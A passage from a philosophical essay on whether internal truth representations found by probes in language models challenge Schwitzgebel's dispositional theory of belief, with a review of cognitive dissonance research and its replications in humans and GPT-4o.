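# Internal truth representations in language models and the dispositional theory of belief

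## What the two theories say belief is, and what a truth probe measures

Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude a person has towards a claim when she takes it to be true. Believing something need not involve strong conviction or even attention. Most adults believe that they have heads, for example, but rarely think about it. Philosophers call the claim a proposition, often written P, and they disagree about what it takes to believe P. Dispositionalists hold that it takes a pattern of tendencies to act, reason and feel as a believer would. Representationalists hold that it takes an internal representation, which is a state inside the believer that stands for P and has a certain function there.

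The dispute over human belief has relied mostly on thought experiments and indirect psychological evidence, because nobody can look inside a person's head and find the state that stands for a given sentence. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are easier to inspect. Researchers can record the numbers a model computes while it processes a statement, and can often tell from them whether the statement is true. This seems to support the representationalist, but how strongly depends on what each side claims and what the researchers measure.

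### Dispositionalism

The stock example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, sorts the dispositions that go with this belief into three groups. Behavioural dispositions include saying "there's beer in my fridge" if the subject comes up, going to the fridge when one wants a beer, and offering a beer to a thirsty guest. Phenomenal dispositions concern conscious experience, such as a readiness to feel surprise on opening the fridge and finding no beer. Cognitive dispositions are dispositions to enter further mental states, such as concluding that there is beer in the house.

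These dispositions hold only if all else is equal. Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge but deny it to a guest because he is stingy. This lapse does not count against his having the belief, because he would return to the usual pattern once the guest left. If Joe denies having beer when he understands the question and has no motive to lie, the lapse does count, because it suggests that he will depart from the pattern in many other situations. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule separates the two sorts of case, and points out that respectable scientific generalisations have the same open-ended exceptions.

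The approach goes back to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who wrote in 1949 that to believe the ice is dangerously thin is to skate warily, shudder and warn other skaters, as well as to say that it is thin. Schwitzgebel's version uses the idea of a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with believing a given proposition. On this view, to believe that P is just to fit the stereotype for that belief closely enough and in the respects that matter, and what counts as close enough varies with the context. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. In the same way, having a hot temper is just a matter of having dispositions such as flaring up at small provocations and cooling off slowly. A person can also fit the stereotype only partly, which leaves room for cases in between believing and not believing.

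This view is more permissive than behaviourism, which tried to define belief by outward behaviour alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) traces one difficulty with that attempt to Roderick Chisholm. A person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas keep off rain, so the definition has to mention other beliefs and desires, which it was meant to eliminate. Schwitzgebel wants only to say when a person believes something, so his account can mention her other mental states.

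### Representationalism

On the rival theory, the person who believes there is beer in the fridge has a representation with that content stored in her mind and available for use. Schwitzgebel's *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) describes how this is supposed to work. She wants a cold beer, retrieves the representation, combines it with her desire in a short piece of practical reasoning, and walks to the kitchen. If someone asks her whether there is beer, she retrieves the same representation and answers yes. On this theory she still has all the dispositions, but they are effects of the belief.

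Representationalists hold that a representation is a belief when it is ready for use as a premise in reasoning and as a guide to getting what one wants. This role distinguishes believing that there is beer in the fridge from merely hoping so, since both involve representing beer as being in the fridge. They disagree about what the representation is like. Jerry Fodor held that it is a sentence in an inner "language of thought", while others have proposed something closer to a map. Fred Dretske required less structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that an organism represents P if it has a subsystem whose function is to enter a certain state only when P holds, and the subsystem is in that state. Some marine bacteria meet this standard with internal magnets that line up with the Earth's field and so steer them away from oxygen-rich water. Dretske did not attribute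 beliefs to the bacteria, because he thought beliefs required an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly by learning and poised to guide behaviour. His account therefore allows an internal state of a language model to represent a fact without being anyone's belief.

Older writers tended to assume that a machine could count as a believer only on a fairly relaxed dispositionalist theory. In *Belief*, an encyclopedia entry sympathetic to representationalism, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) remark that language models give reason to doubt this assumption, because a model with complex enough internal representations might count as a believer on a wider range of theories.

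### Superficial and deep theories

Schwitzgebel calls his own theory superficial. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012) defines the term relative to a chosen class of surface phenomena. A theory is superficial if it identifies a property with a pattern in those phenomena, and deep if it identifies the property with something else that explains or underwrites the pattern. A superficial theory of cats might identify being a cat with having four legs, fur, a heart and a habit of chasing small animals, while a deep theory might require a certain evolutionary history. Only the superficial theory would count a perfect duplicate of a cat, formed by chance from loose matter, as a cat.

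Schwitzgebel counts a believer's behaviour, experience, and transitions between mental states as the surface of belief. Brain states and low-level functional architecture lie below it. By the same standard, the text a language model produces or would produce is on the surface, and the numbers it computes along the way are below it.

Two imaginary cases show how the theories differ. In the first, a future brain scanner finds in Andi's head a sentence, in the language of thought, that means "giraffes are born six feet tall". Yet Andi would guess three feet if asked, would assume that a six-foot giraffe in a photograph was not a newborn, and would be astonished if a zookeeper told her the truth. If the stored sentence is enough for belief, Andi believes that giraffes are born six feet tall. Schwitzgebel thinks she plainly does not. In the second case, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,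 an alien called Rudolfo settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan, and nobody knows what goes on inside his head. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, but a representationalist can't tell whether he does without knowing what is inside his head. Representationalists may reply that intuitions about Andi and Rudolfo are a poor guide to what belief is, and Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, the most persistent critics of the dispositional theory, prefer to argue from experimental psychology.

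### Belief without a requirement of consciousness

Schwitzgebel's full theory includes experiences in the stereotype for a belief, because people who wonder what a friend believes want to know about her private doubts and worries as well as what she will do. Someone who says that P while inwardly thinking the opposite is at best a doubtful case of believing P. So something with no experiences could be at most a borderline case, however well it behaved. Nobody knows how to establish whether a language model has experiences.

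To get round this, Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, introduces the term belief*, with an asterisk. A system believes* that P if it has the right behavioural dispositions, plus cognitive dispositions that one can spell out in terms of behavioural ones. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France, say, if it meets roughly these conditions:

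- When someone asks directly, it consistently answers that Paris is the capital, or gives text to the same effect.
- It frequently produces such text when the fact bears on something else it is writing, for instance when the fact supports an answer to another question.
- It rarely denies the fact, or writes what would read as ignorance of it if a human had written it, and it rarely denies the fact's obvious consequences.
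- When the fact and other things the model believes* plainly imply some further claim, and the truth of that claim matters to what the model is about to write, it commonly states the claim or enters a state that makes stating it later more likely.
- These dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence against the fact turns up.

Schwitzgebel deliberately keeps the conditions loose, asking only that an ascription of belief* be good enough for the purpose at hand. In March 2025 he judged that models at the time did not meet the conditions in general, though they came close on common knowledge such as the capital of France. His example of a failure was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which named iron as the element two places to the right of manganese, then named cobalt a few lines later.

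That verdict is out of date. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested a range of models in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each setting had 500 cases, and the models answered 16 differently framed questions about each case. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From a model's answers to one kind of question, Smolin and Wilder inferred a number between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the model's answers to the other kind. For highly capable models, the predictions reached a concordance index of 0.8 to 0.95, where 1 means that they rank the answers perfectly and 0.5 is chance. The predictions were much worse for less capable models.

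Smolin and Wilder did not test Schwitzgebel's conditions one by one, and they found that a model's degree of belief can change while it reasons, so their study provides less evidence about stability than about coherence. But the first four conditions mostly require coherence across differently worded questions, which the researchers established from outputs alone.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, distinguish wide dispositionalism, which includes dispositions to have experiences, from narrow dispositionalism, which leaves them out. On Robert Stalnaker's narrow theory, to believe that P is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that few theories of belief have ever required an accompanying experience, and that we could plausibly know that visiting aliens had beliefs while remaining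 unsure whether they were conscious. Belief* is the same as belief on a narrow theory and something less than belief on Schwitzgebel's. The rest of the discussion can use belief* because the dispute about internal structure arises for it in the same way, and no experiment with probes bears on consciousness.

### Activations and probes

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which may be a word or a piece of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

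The computation runs in stages called layers, and a large model has dozens of them. The model first turns each word of the text into a long list of numbers. At every layer it recalculates the list at each word position using the lists at earlier positions, so the list at the word "capital" comes to carry information about which country the sentence has mentioned. The final list at the last position yields the probabilities for the next word. The list at one layer and one word position is called an activation, and in a large model it contains thousands of numbers. Activations last only while the model processes a particular text. The model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training that determine how each layer calculates, stay the same from one text to the next.

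A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on these activations. Suppose she wants one for truth. She collects statements whose truth she knows, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", runs each through the model, and saves the activation at a chosen layer, often at the statement's last word. If the activation consists of the numbers h₁ to hₙ, a linear probe computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

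where w₁ to wₙ are the probe's own weights (separate from the model's) and b is a constant. The last step is a threshold: a score above zero counts as "true" and a score below zero as "false". Many researchers first convert the score into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and set the threshold at 0.5, which comes to the same thing.

If an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and a probe had weights (1.5, 0.5, −2) and constant −0.5, the score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, and the probe would classify the statement as true. Another statement with the activation (0.5, 1, 1) would score 0.75 + 0.5 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.25, and the probe would classify it as false. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the classifications match the known answers as closely as possible. The researcher then tests the probe on statements that were not used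 in training.

Geometrically, each activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, and the probe's weights are an arrow in that space. The score measures how far along the arrow a point lies. If true statements lie mostly towards one end and false statements towards the other, the arrow marks a truth direction. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) credits Marks and Tegmark with showing in 2024 that large models represent truth in approximately this way.

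A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation can separate true statements from false ones. The probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies truth in the training set, such as familiar wording, so researchers also test it on statements of a different kind. The probe is also not part of the model, and an activation can contain information that no later layer uses. To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene, for example by adding a multiple of the arrow to the activation while the model is running and checking whether the output changes. Li and colleagues reported in 2023, according to the same paper, that such interventions can make a model more truthful.

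### The argument against dispositionalism

Together, findings like these suggest the argument reconstructed below, which none of the authors discussed so far states in quite this form.

1. Language models contain internal states that track whether statements are true.
2. These states play the role of belief in the model.
3. They have the form that representationalism requires.
4. If such states explain the model's behaviour, then the model's beliefs are those states and not its dispositions.

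Therefore dispositionalism is false of language models.

Probes directly address the first premise, but the second requires more. Beliefs can be false, so a state that plays the role of belief should follow what the model takes to be true, even when the model is mistaken. The model should also rely on that state when it answers questions and draws inferences. A probe trained on the correct answers does not by itself show that either condition is met.

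Representationalists differ on how demanding the third premise is. Dretske's requirements are fairly light. Schwitzgebel's *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) argues against a much stronger version, which he finds in Fodor and Mandelbaum and calls "industrial-strength". This strong representationalism has four commitments: a believer that P normally has a representation with exactly that content (Presence); the representation is either there or not, with hardly any halfway cases (Discreteness); beliefs and desires cause actions and inferences in virtue of their contents (Kinematics); and each action or inference comes from particular stored representations rather than closely related ones (Specificity). A direction that separates true statements from false ones in general seems different in kind from a stored representation that there is beer in the fridge.

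The fourth premise is philosophical, and the argument depends on it most, because a dispositionalist could accept the other three without giving up any part of the theory. Schwitzgebel means his account of belief to cover aliens and AI systems as well as people, so if the fourth premise is also true and the account fails for language models, he cannot keep it in that general form.

### Constitution, causation and evidence

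What a belief consists in, what causes the behaviour that goes with it, and what counts as good evidence that someone has it are three different questions. Confusing them makes it easy to infer the conclusion from the first premise.

A glass's fragility is its disposition to break when struck. The way its molecules bond explains why it breaks, and philosophers call such an underlying structure the categorical base of the disposition. An engineer who examined the bonding could tell that the glass was fragile without striking it. She would have excellent internal evidence and would know the cause, but the fragility would still be only a disposition to break. A dispositionalist can likewise treat a truth probe as an instrument for examining the base of a model's dispositions. Conversely, a representationalist may take what people say and do as evidence of what they have stored.

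Everyday talk of causes also doesn't settle whether a belief is an inner item or a disposition. As Schwitzgebel points out, we say that a glass broke because it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition. So we can say that Joe went to the fridge because he believed there was beer in it without implying that his belief was an inner item that set him moving.

The two theories disagree about what constitutes belief. Schwitzgebel's *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) allows that a stored representation might explain why someone acts and reacts like a person who believes there is beer in the fridge. On his view, her dispositions would still be what makes her a believer, while a representationalist would say it is the architecture underlying them. Even a perfect correlation between the dispositions and the architecture would not settle this disagreement, so the fourth premise needs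 support that no probe can provide.

Schwitzgebel has at times given evidence a larger role in deciding what constitutes belief. In a 2016 blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, he imagined cognitive science advancing enough to identify the architectural structure a person has if she believes that her daughter is at school, and wrote that he would then abandon dispositionalism. By 2022 he was more guarded, saying in the comments under the later post that the success of a representationalist architecture would weaken his case for a superficial theory but might not destroy it.

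## The case against dispositionalism from human psychology

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distrust everyday judgements about who believes what because people pick up, store and use representations unconsciously, with surprising effects on behaviour. In 2018 they set out a series of facts, some from cognitive science and some from common sense, that they think a theory of belief should explain. They argue that representationalism explains each fact, while dispositionalism only restates it.

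Dispositionalists can reply to nearly every finding that a theory of what belief is need not say where a believer's dispositions come from. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reject this reply because they hold that whatever best explains the facts about belief also determines what belief is. That principle needs its own philosophical defence. Dispositionalists can also give a more specific reply to most of the findings.

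### Cards, names and contents

Suppose an experimenter hands someone a pack of cards and asks her to make a pile of the spades and clubs. A second person gets the same pack and is asked to make a pile of the non-diamonds and non-hearts. Both should end up with the same pile, but Jerome Bruner and colleagues found in 1956 that people given the positive instruction are much faster and make fewer mistakes.

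Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute this difference to the form of the representation that guides each person. The positive sorter classes a spade as a spade and matches it directly to what she believes her task is. The negative sorter probably classes the card as a spade too, but she must then translate "spade" into "non-diamond and non-heart" before she can place it. They argue that a disposition to sort spades and clubs is the same as a disposition to sort non-diamonds and non-hearts, so a dispositionalist should expect no difference. The dispositionalist could reply that believing one has the negative task just is being disposed to sort slowly and badly, but they then ask where that disposition comes from.

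This is a little unfair to Schwitzgebel, whose stereotypes cover more than the final pile. The two sorters would describe their task differently, hesitate at different points and rehearse different words to themselves, so his account can distinguish their states. It's also doubtful that their beliefs differ. Anyone familiar with playing cards knows that the spades and clubs are the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, and either sorter would agree, if asked, that both descriptions fitted her task. They differ in the rule they use to sort the cards. The experiment is good evidence that people use structured representations when they follow instructions, but weaker evidence that their beliefs consist of such representations.

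The case of names is harder for the dispositionalist. A person can believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without believing that Samuel Clemens did, although Twain and Clemens were the same man. Philosophers call this feature of belief opacity. A representationalist can say that the person has two representations of one man and does not know that they stand for the same person. Schwitzgebel treats such cases as in-between belief. For example, the person might point to a photograph of Clemens when asked who wrote the novel, yet deny that anyone called Clemens wrote it. This description is perhaps better than a flat yes or no, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that it assumes opacity without explaining it. Schwitzgebel could reply that the person's dispositions are mixed because the person keeps two mental files on one man, but he would then be borrowing the representationalist's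 explanation.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's argument from truth depends less on evidence. Beliefs can be true or false, as can sentences and other representations, but it is odd to call a disposition, such as a glass's fragility, true. A dispositionalist can answer that a belief is true when the proposition believed is true, and that the believer's dispositions determine which proposition that is. Stalnaker's theory identifies the proposition by what would have to be true for the believer's actions to satisfy her desires. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a supplementary theory of this kind may be possible, but prefer to explain truth and opacity together with a single kind of inner item. They must still explain how an inner item comes to represent anything, which reduces the advantage of using one kind of item for both.

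They also point out that different attitudes can have the same content. A person can believe that it will rain, doubt it or hope for it, and on their theory these are different relations to the same representation. They add that people seem able to believe anything they can say, and to say anything they can believe, which would make sense if thoughts and sentences both have parts that combine in similar ways. They concede that dispositionalism is consistent with all of this. A dispositionalist might add that attitudes have the same content because people use the same sentence to describe what someone believes and what she hopes. But this doesn't explain why a creature that can believe something can generally also hope for it or doubt it, whereas a shared stock of representations would.

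### Priming and unconscious inference

Some of the evidence concerns thought in general. In a standard priming experiment, a person reads one word and then decides as fast as she can whether a string of letters is a word. She recognises "nurse" faster than "tree" after reading "doctor". A plausible explanation is that the mind stores concepts in a network, so activating one partly activates its neighbours. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish this well-established effect from claims that reading certain words changes how people behave, which have held up much less well in replications.

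They connect priming with an older argument from Fodor. People who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can generally also think that the mouse sees the tiger. We would expect this if both thoughts consisted of the same concepts in a different order. Beliefs are thoughts, so they should have parts too, but dispositions don't seem to have parts that can be rearranged.

A dispositionalist can accept that the mind stores concepts in a network, since a link between "doctor" and "nurse" isn't a belief about doctors or nurses. The argument from rearrangement is stronger because it applies to what people are able to believe. But it shows only that people's capacities for belief come in related groups. It leaves open whether each belief is an item with the same structure as the sentence that reports it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum anticipate that Schwitzgebel may say his theory was never meant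 to explain such things. They reply that something must explain them, and that since psychologists need structured representations anyway, it makes sense to use them in the theory of belief.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's best laboratory evidence for this is about inference. In a 2012 study, Carlo Reverberi and colleagues showed people sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", followed by a number that appeared too briefly to notice. A hidden 3 made people respond faster to an 8, but a hidden 8 did not make them respond faster to a 3. So people seemed to be using modus ponens, the valid inference from "if P then Q" and P to Q, without knowing they had seen the second premise. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that a mental rule responds to the form of the representations, much as a computer program does.

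The result fits Schwitzgebel's theory. The stereotype for believing that there is an 8 if there is a 3 includes a readiness to conclude that there is an 8 on learning that there is a 3, but no readiness to make the reverse inference. The theory doesn't require the inference to be conscious, but it also doesn't explain the mechanism behind it. A rule that operates on the form of sentences in the head is a serious candidate. If that explanation is right, it supports representationalism more directly than priming does, because it concerns what people do with the premises they accept.

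### Cognitive dissonance

The evidence so far suggests that the mind contains structured representations, but it does little to show what distinguishes a belief from other states that have them. To address this, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum turn to social psychology, especially Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, developed in the 1950s. Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with one another or with their behaviour, and that this discomfort motivates them to remove the conflict. They often do so in the easiest way, which may not be the most rational.

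In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had people turn knobs, a task designed to be boring and pointless. Afterwards they asked each participant to tell the next person in line that the study had been fun, and paid some of them $1 for this lie and others $20. The participants then rated how much they had liked the task. Those paid $1 gave it higher ratings than those paid $20, the opposite of what we would expect if rewards made people like whatever they are associated with.

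Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the result by the participants' beliefs about themselves. A large payment gave those who received it a good reason to lie. People who lied for 1 dollar had no such excuse, so their lie conflicted with their belief that they were good people. They could escape the conflict by deciding that the task had been fun, because then they would not have lied.

In another experimental design, known as free choice, people rank a set of similar items, such as 12 record albums, and then choose between two that they ranked almost equally. When they rank the whole set again, the album they chose tends to move up and the one they rejected tends to move down. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum note that the shift occurs in people who do not remember their first ranking, including people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new explicit memories. They infer that the process is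 unconscious.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum apply the theory to one of Schwitzgebel's own examples. A mother insists that her son does not smoke marijuana, but is suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes. She also loudly criticises a friend's parenting because the friend's child smokes it. Schwitzgebel sees her as partly believing that her son smokes and partly not. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think she believes both that he does and that he doesn't. Talk of teenage smoking activates both beliefs, and she relieves the resulting discomfort by being hard on her friend. They say that Schwitzgebel recognises this behaviour as familiar but has no explanation for it.

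He can describe it. A tendency to feel uneasy at contrary evidence is a phenomenal disposition, and nothing prevents dispositions from changing in lawlike ways. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite the "sleeper effect", in which information that someone rejects because of its source gains credibility over time. They ask how a disposition could grow stronger if nothing ever triggered it. But ordinary dispositions often do this. A rubber band left in a drawer becomes easier to snap even though nobody stretches it. Something inside the rubber band has changed, and the dispositionalist can say the same of the person.

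### How the dissonance findings have fared

The more serious problem for the dissonance argument is that some of its evidence no longer looks reliable. After the early studies, researchers largely stopped varying the payment and instead varied whether people felt free to refuse. Typically they asked students to write in favour of a policy the students opposed. The theory predicts that students who feel free to refuse will become more favourable to the policy than those who don't, because they can't excuse what they wrote by saying they were made to write it.

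*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of this prediction so far, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. The design is based on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, so it does not repeat the comparison between 1 dollar and 20 dollars. In most laboratories, the unpopular policy was a tuition increase. One group of students wrote arguments for the policy after the experimenter reminded them that they were free to refuse, and a second group was simply told to write such arguments. A third group was free to refuse but wrote about other policies that a university committee might consider.

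Students who received the reminder felt much freer to refuse, but it made no difference to what they thought of the policy. On a scale where higher numbers meant more support, they averaged 2.60, against 2.66 for students who received an order and 2.14 for those who wrote about something else. Psychologists often express such differences as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Croyle and Cooper had reported a d of 2.40 for free choice, with only ten people in each group. Vaidis and colleagues found −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Writing in favour of the policy, rather than about something else, had a small effect of 0.26.

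These results count against the explanation that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum favour. If people changed their beliefs to keep seeing themselves as good, an order should have given them an excuse and reduced the change. The small effect of writing the arguments could still come from dissonance, as Festinger's original emphasis on inconsistency would suggest. But people may also persuade themselves by spending several minutes thinking up reasons for something.

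The students' reports of how they felt are mixed evidence for dissonance. Those who argued against their own views reported feeling more conflicted and uncomfortable than those who did not, as the theory predicts. But among students who had been free to refuse, those who felt worse ended up less favourable to the policy. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people change their minds to relieve the discomfort. However, the students with the firmest views may have been both the most uncomfortable and the hardest to persuade. Vaidis and colleagues had not planned this analysis and are cautious about it.

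The problem may extend beyond one design. *When replication fails* (Sleegers, 2024), a reply to commentaries on the replication, reports that studies across dissonance research have tended to be too small to detect the effects under study, and that the field has made little use of open-science practices.

The free-choice experiments have a different weakness. A ranking is an imperfect measure of what someone likes, and a later choice gives more information about it. If E. J. ranks two albums sixth and seventh and then picks the seventh, he may well have preferred it from the start. His second ranking would then probably place it higher even if his tastes had not changed. Amnesia would not prevent this shift, whereas someone who remembered his first ranking might just repeat it. To show a real change of attitude, researchers need a comparison group who rank everything twice before they choose.

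Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also claim that people with a very strong belief become more convinced when they encounter evidence against it, an effect known as belief polarization. They cite *When Prophecy Fails*, the 1956 book in which Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described the followers of Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife. Martin predicted that a flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue believers. According to the book, the group became more committed when the flood did not come, and began seeking converts, which it had previously avoided.

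Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, uses newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive to argue that nearly the reverse happened. The group had sought converts well before the date. Afterwards Martin recanted, the members soon abandoned the prophecy, and the group dissolved. Kelly also cites later studies of other groups whose prophecies had failed. A 1962 study of a group of Pentecostals found neither lasting conviction nor a drive for converts, and a 1983 study of a Baha'i group found that the failure had reduced its size, conviction and enthusiasm. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions had harmed their efforts to win converts.

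Kelly also accuses Festinger, Riecken and Schachter of deliberate misrepresentation. In *When Criticism Fails*, Baggio and Amouroux (2026) reply that the archive does not establish intent. They show, for instance, that Riecken, who had joined the group under cover, repeatedly told its members that he received no messages from the aliens. But they do not dispute that Kelly's broader thesis may be correct. The argument about belief depends only on what the group did, and the account of this in *When Prophecy Fails* is no longer good evidence that disconfirmation strengthens belief.

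Schwitzgebel complained that psychologically grounded theories of belief were optimistic promises or cartoon sketches, and the dissonance findings were a large part of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's answer. Without the effect of choice and the flying-saucer group, those findings show only that people are uncomfortable when their views and actions conflict, and that arguing for something makes them slightly more favourable to it. Both effects fit easily into a dispositional stereotype. The evidence from names and unconscious inference does not depend on dissonance and still favours structured representations, but it does much less to show which laws make a state a belief.

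### Human minds and belief in general

Schwitzgebel has a further reply that would apply even if every experiment had held up. His account covers believers of any kind, while Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's evidence is about humans. If human beliefs depend on stored sentences and change according to the laws of dissonance, that would explain how humans come to have the dispositions of believers, but Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, might come to have them in some other way.

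The laws of dissonance are especially awkward to require of every believer, because they describe failures of rationality. Suppose Rudolfo never rationalised, and calmly gave up his opinions whenever the evidence was against them. Most people would think him an unusually reasonable believer, but if those laws are part of what makes a state a belief, he is at best a borderline believer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could restrict their theory to human belief, or count a state as a belief when it obeys most of the laws. Either change would make the theory more plausible, but would also weaken it as an objection to an account meant to cover all believers.

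Schwitzgebel's comparison of belief with personality traits, such as a hot temper, supports the same reply. Psychologists can investigate what makes people hot-tempered without assuming that a hot temper is an item in the brain. If traits can be dispositional and still useful in psychology, it's not clear why beliefs can't be.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that traits are not parts of causal-mechanical explanations. Barack Obama's conscientiousness helps us understand why he has no credit card debt, and lets us predict that he won't leave dirty dishes in the sink. But it isn't a particular thing that interacts with his perceptions and plans to make him wash the dishes. They therefore think that a purely dispositional psychology would have some value but would not explain how behaviour comes about. If psychologists found structures that produced conscientious behaviour, Quilty-Dunn and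 Mandelbaum would expect the trait to be reduced to those structures, as they want belief to be.

If a person believes that all tigers are striped and that this animal is a tiger, the two beliefs combine to give her a new one, that the animal is striped. Character traits such as conscientiousness and a hot temper don't combine in this way. Inference is therefore the best support for treating beliefs as working parts, which is why the experiment on unconscious modus ponens matters more to the argument than the effect of a 1 dollar bribe. Schwitzgebel can still count a readiness to combine premises among a believer's dispositions.

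### What psychofunctionalism requires

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call their theory psychofunctionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its role, meaning what typically causes it and what it does. Psychofunctionalists describe this role using the laws that cognitive science discovers, rather than common sense, as some other functionalists do. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, to believe P is to stand in a certain relation to a structured mental representation that means P. Laws about how people acquire, store and change beliefs determine what that relation is.

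They list several such laws. People acquire beliefs automatically, without first deciding whether to accept them. Contrary evidence makes them uncomfortable, and they change their beliefs in ways that relieve the discomfort. A belief tends to grow stronger over time even if left alone, and more so if the person keeps returning to it. The more often they activate it, the easier it becomes to retrieve.

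An internal state that only tracked whether statements were true would not satisfy this theory. A probe can give different scores to "the tiger sees the mouse" and "the mouse sees the tiger", but we can't tell from the scores whether the model has built the two contents from common parts. We also can't tell from a probe's success in classifying statements how a state arises, how long it lasts or what happens to it when the model is given contrary evidence. The experiments on language models that come closest to testing for one of these laws did not use probes.

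### Dissonance in GPT-4o

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried a version of the essay experiment on GPT-4o. They had it write 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 on an unrelated topic, the normal distribution. After each essay they asked it four questions about Putin, such as how good a leader he was, and told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. Its ratings still moved strongly in the direction of the essay. Compared with the ratings after the unrelated essays, the effect size was 2.16 for essays in favour and 1.80 for essays against, far larger than psychologists usually find in people.

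Lehr and colleagues saw that this need not involve anything like dissonance. Warm words about Putin earlier in the text may make the model more likely to produce further warm words. They therefore ran a second experiment with 900 essays. In half of the runs, they told GPT-4o that it could choose freely which kind of essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful to them. In the other half, they told it which kind to write. They reasoned that if the text of the essay alone caused the effect, offering a choice should make no difference.

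Offering GPT-4o a choice did make a difference. On a scale where 0 was the average rating and 1 was the typical spread, it rated Putin at 1.24 after "choosing" to praise him and 0.85 after being ordered to. For critical essays, the ratings were −1.08 and −0.91. The researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, grade the essays to check whether the offer of a choice had only made them more persuasive. The effect remained after they adjusted for the grades. They concluded that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self, but left open how closely the underlying mechanism resembles ours.

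Lehr and colleagues treated the effect of choice as the sign of humanlike dissonance, but Vaidis and colleagues did not find that effect in a replication with thousands of people. GPT-4o therefore behaved more like people as psychology textbooks describe them than like the participants in the replication. The model may have learned from its training text how people in such studies are supposed to respond, though neither experiment tests this.

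Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) object in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that any effect in a language model depends on its context, so one cannot treat "context" as a rival explanation and rule it out. They repeated the first GPT-4o experiment in three versions, each comparing essays the model had written with essays the user supplied. The ratings shifted in the direction of the essay either way. A person may well be moved by reading someone else's essay, but she has no act of her own to justify. Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on choice, so they have not directly explained its result. They do point out that small changes in a prompt's wording can have large and arbitrary effects on a model's output, and offering the model a choice changes the wording.

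Lehr's group answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had described the behaviour as mimicry of human dissonance and had never suggested that GPT-4o was sentient. They also presented new data that they say invalidate their critics' evidence.

Even if the effect of choice is robust, it falls short of what psychofunctionalism requires. Dissonance is supposed to change a person's stored belief lastingly. Writing an essay does not change a model's weights, so GPT-4o's new opinion of Putin would last only while the essay remained in its context. The researchers also inferred the change by comparing ratings after different essays, without asking the model for its view beforehand. A better test would measure the model's view before the essay, find the internal state responsible for it, and check whether conflict with the essay caused that state to change.

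## What truth probes find inside language models

A test like that needs an internal state that researchers can locate and measure, and the best candidates come from work with truth probes. The first premise of the argument against dispositionalism is that language models contain states that track whether statements are true. Researchers can easily train a probe to sort true sentences of one kind from false ones, but most of the research has been about the much harder task of showing that the same internal state keeps tracking truth when the topic, grammar or wording changes.

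### The first truth probes

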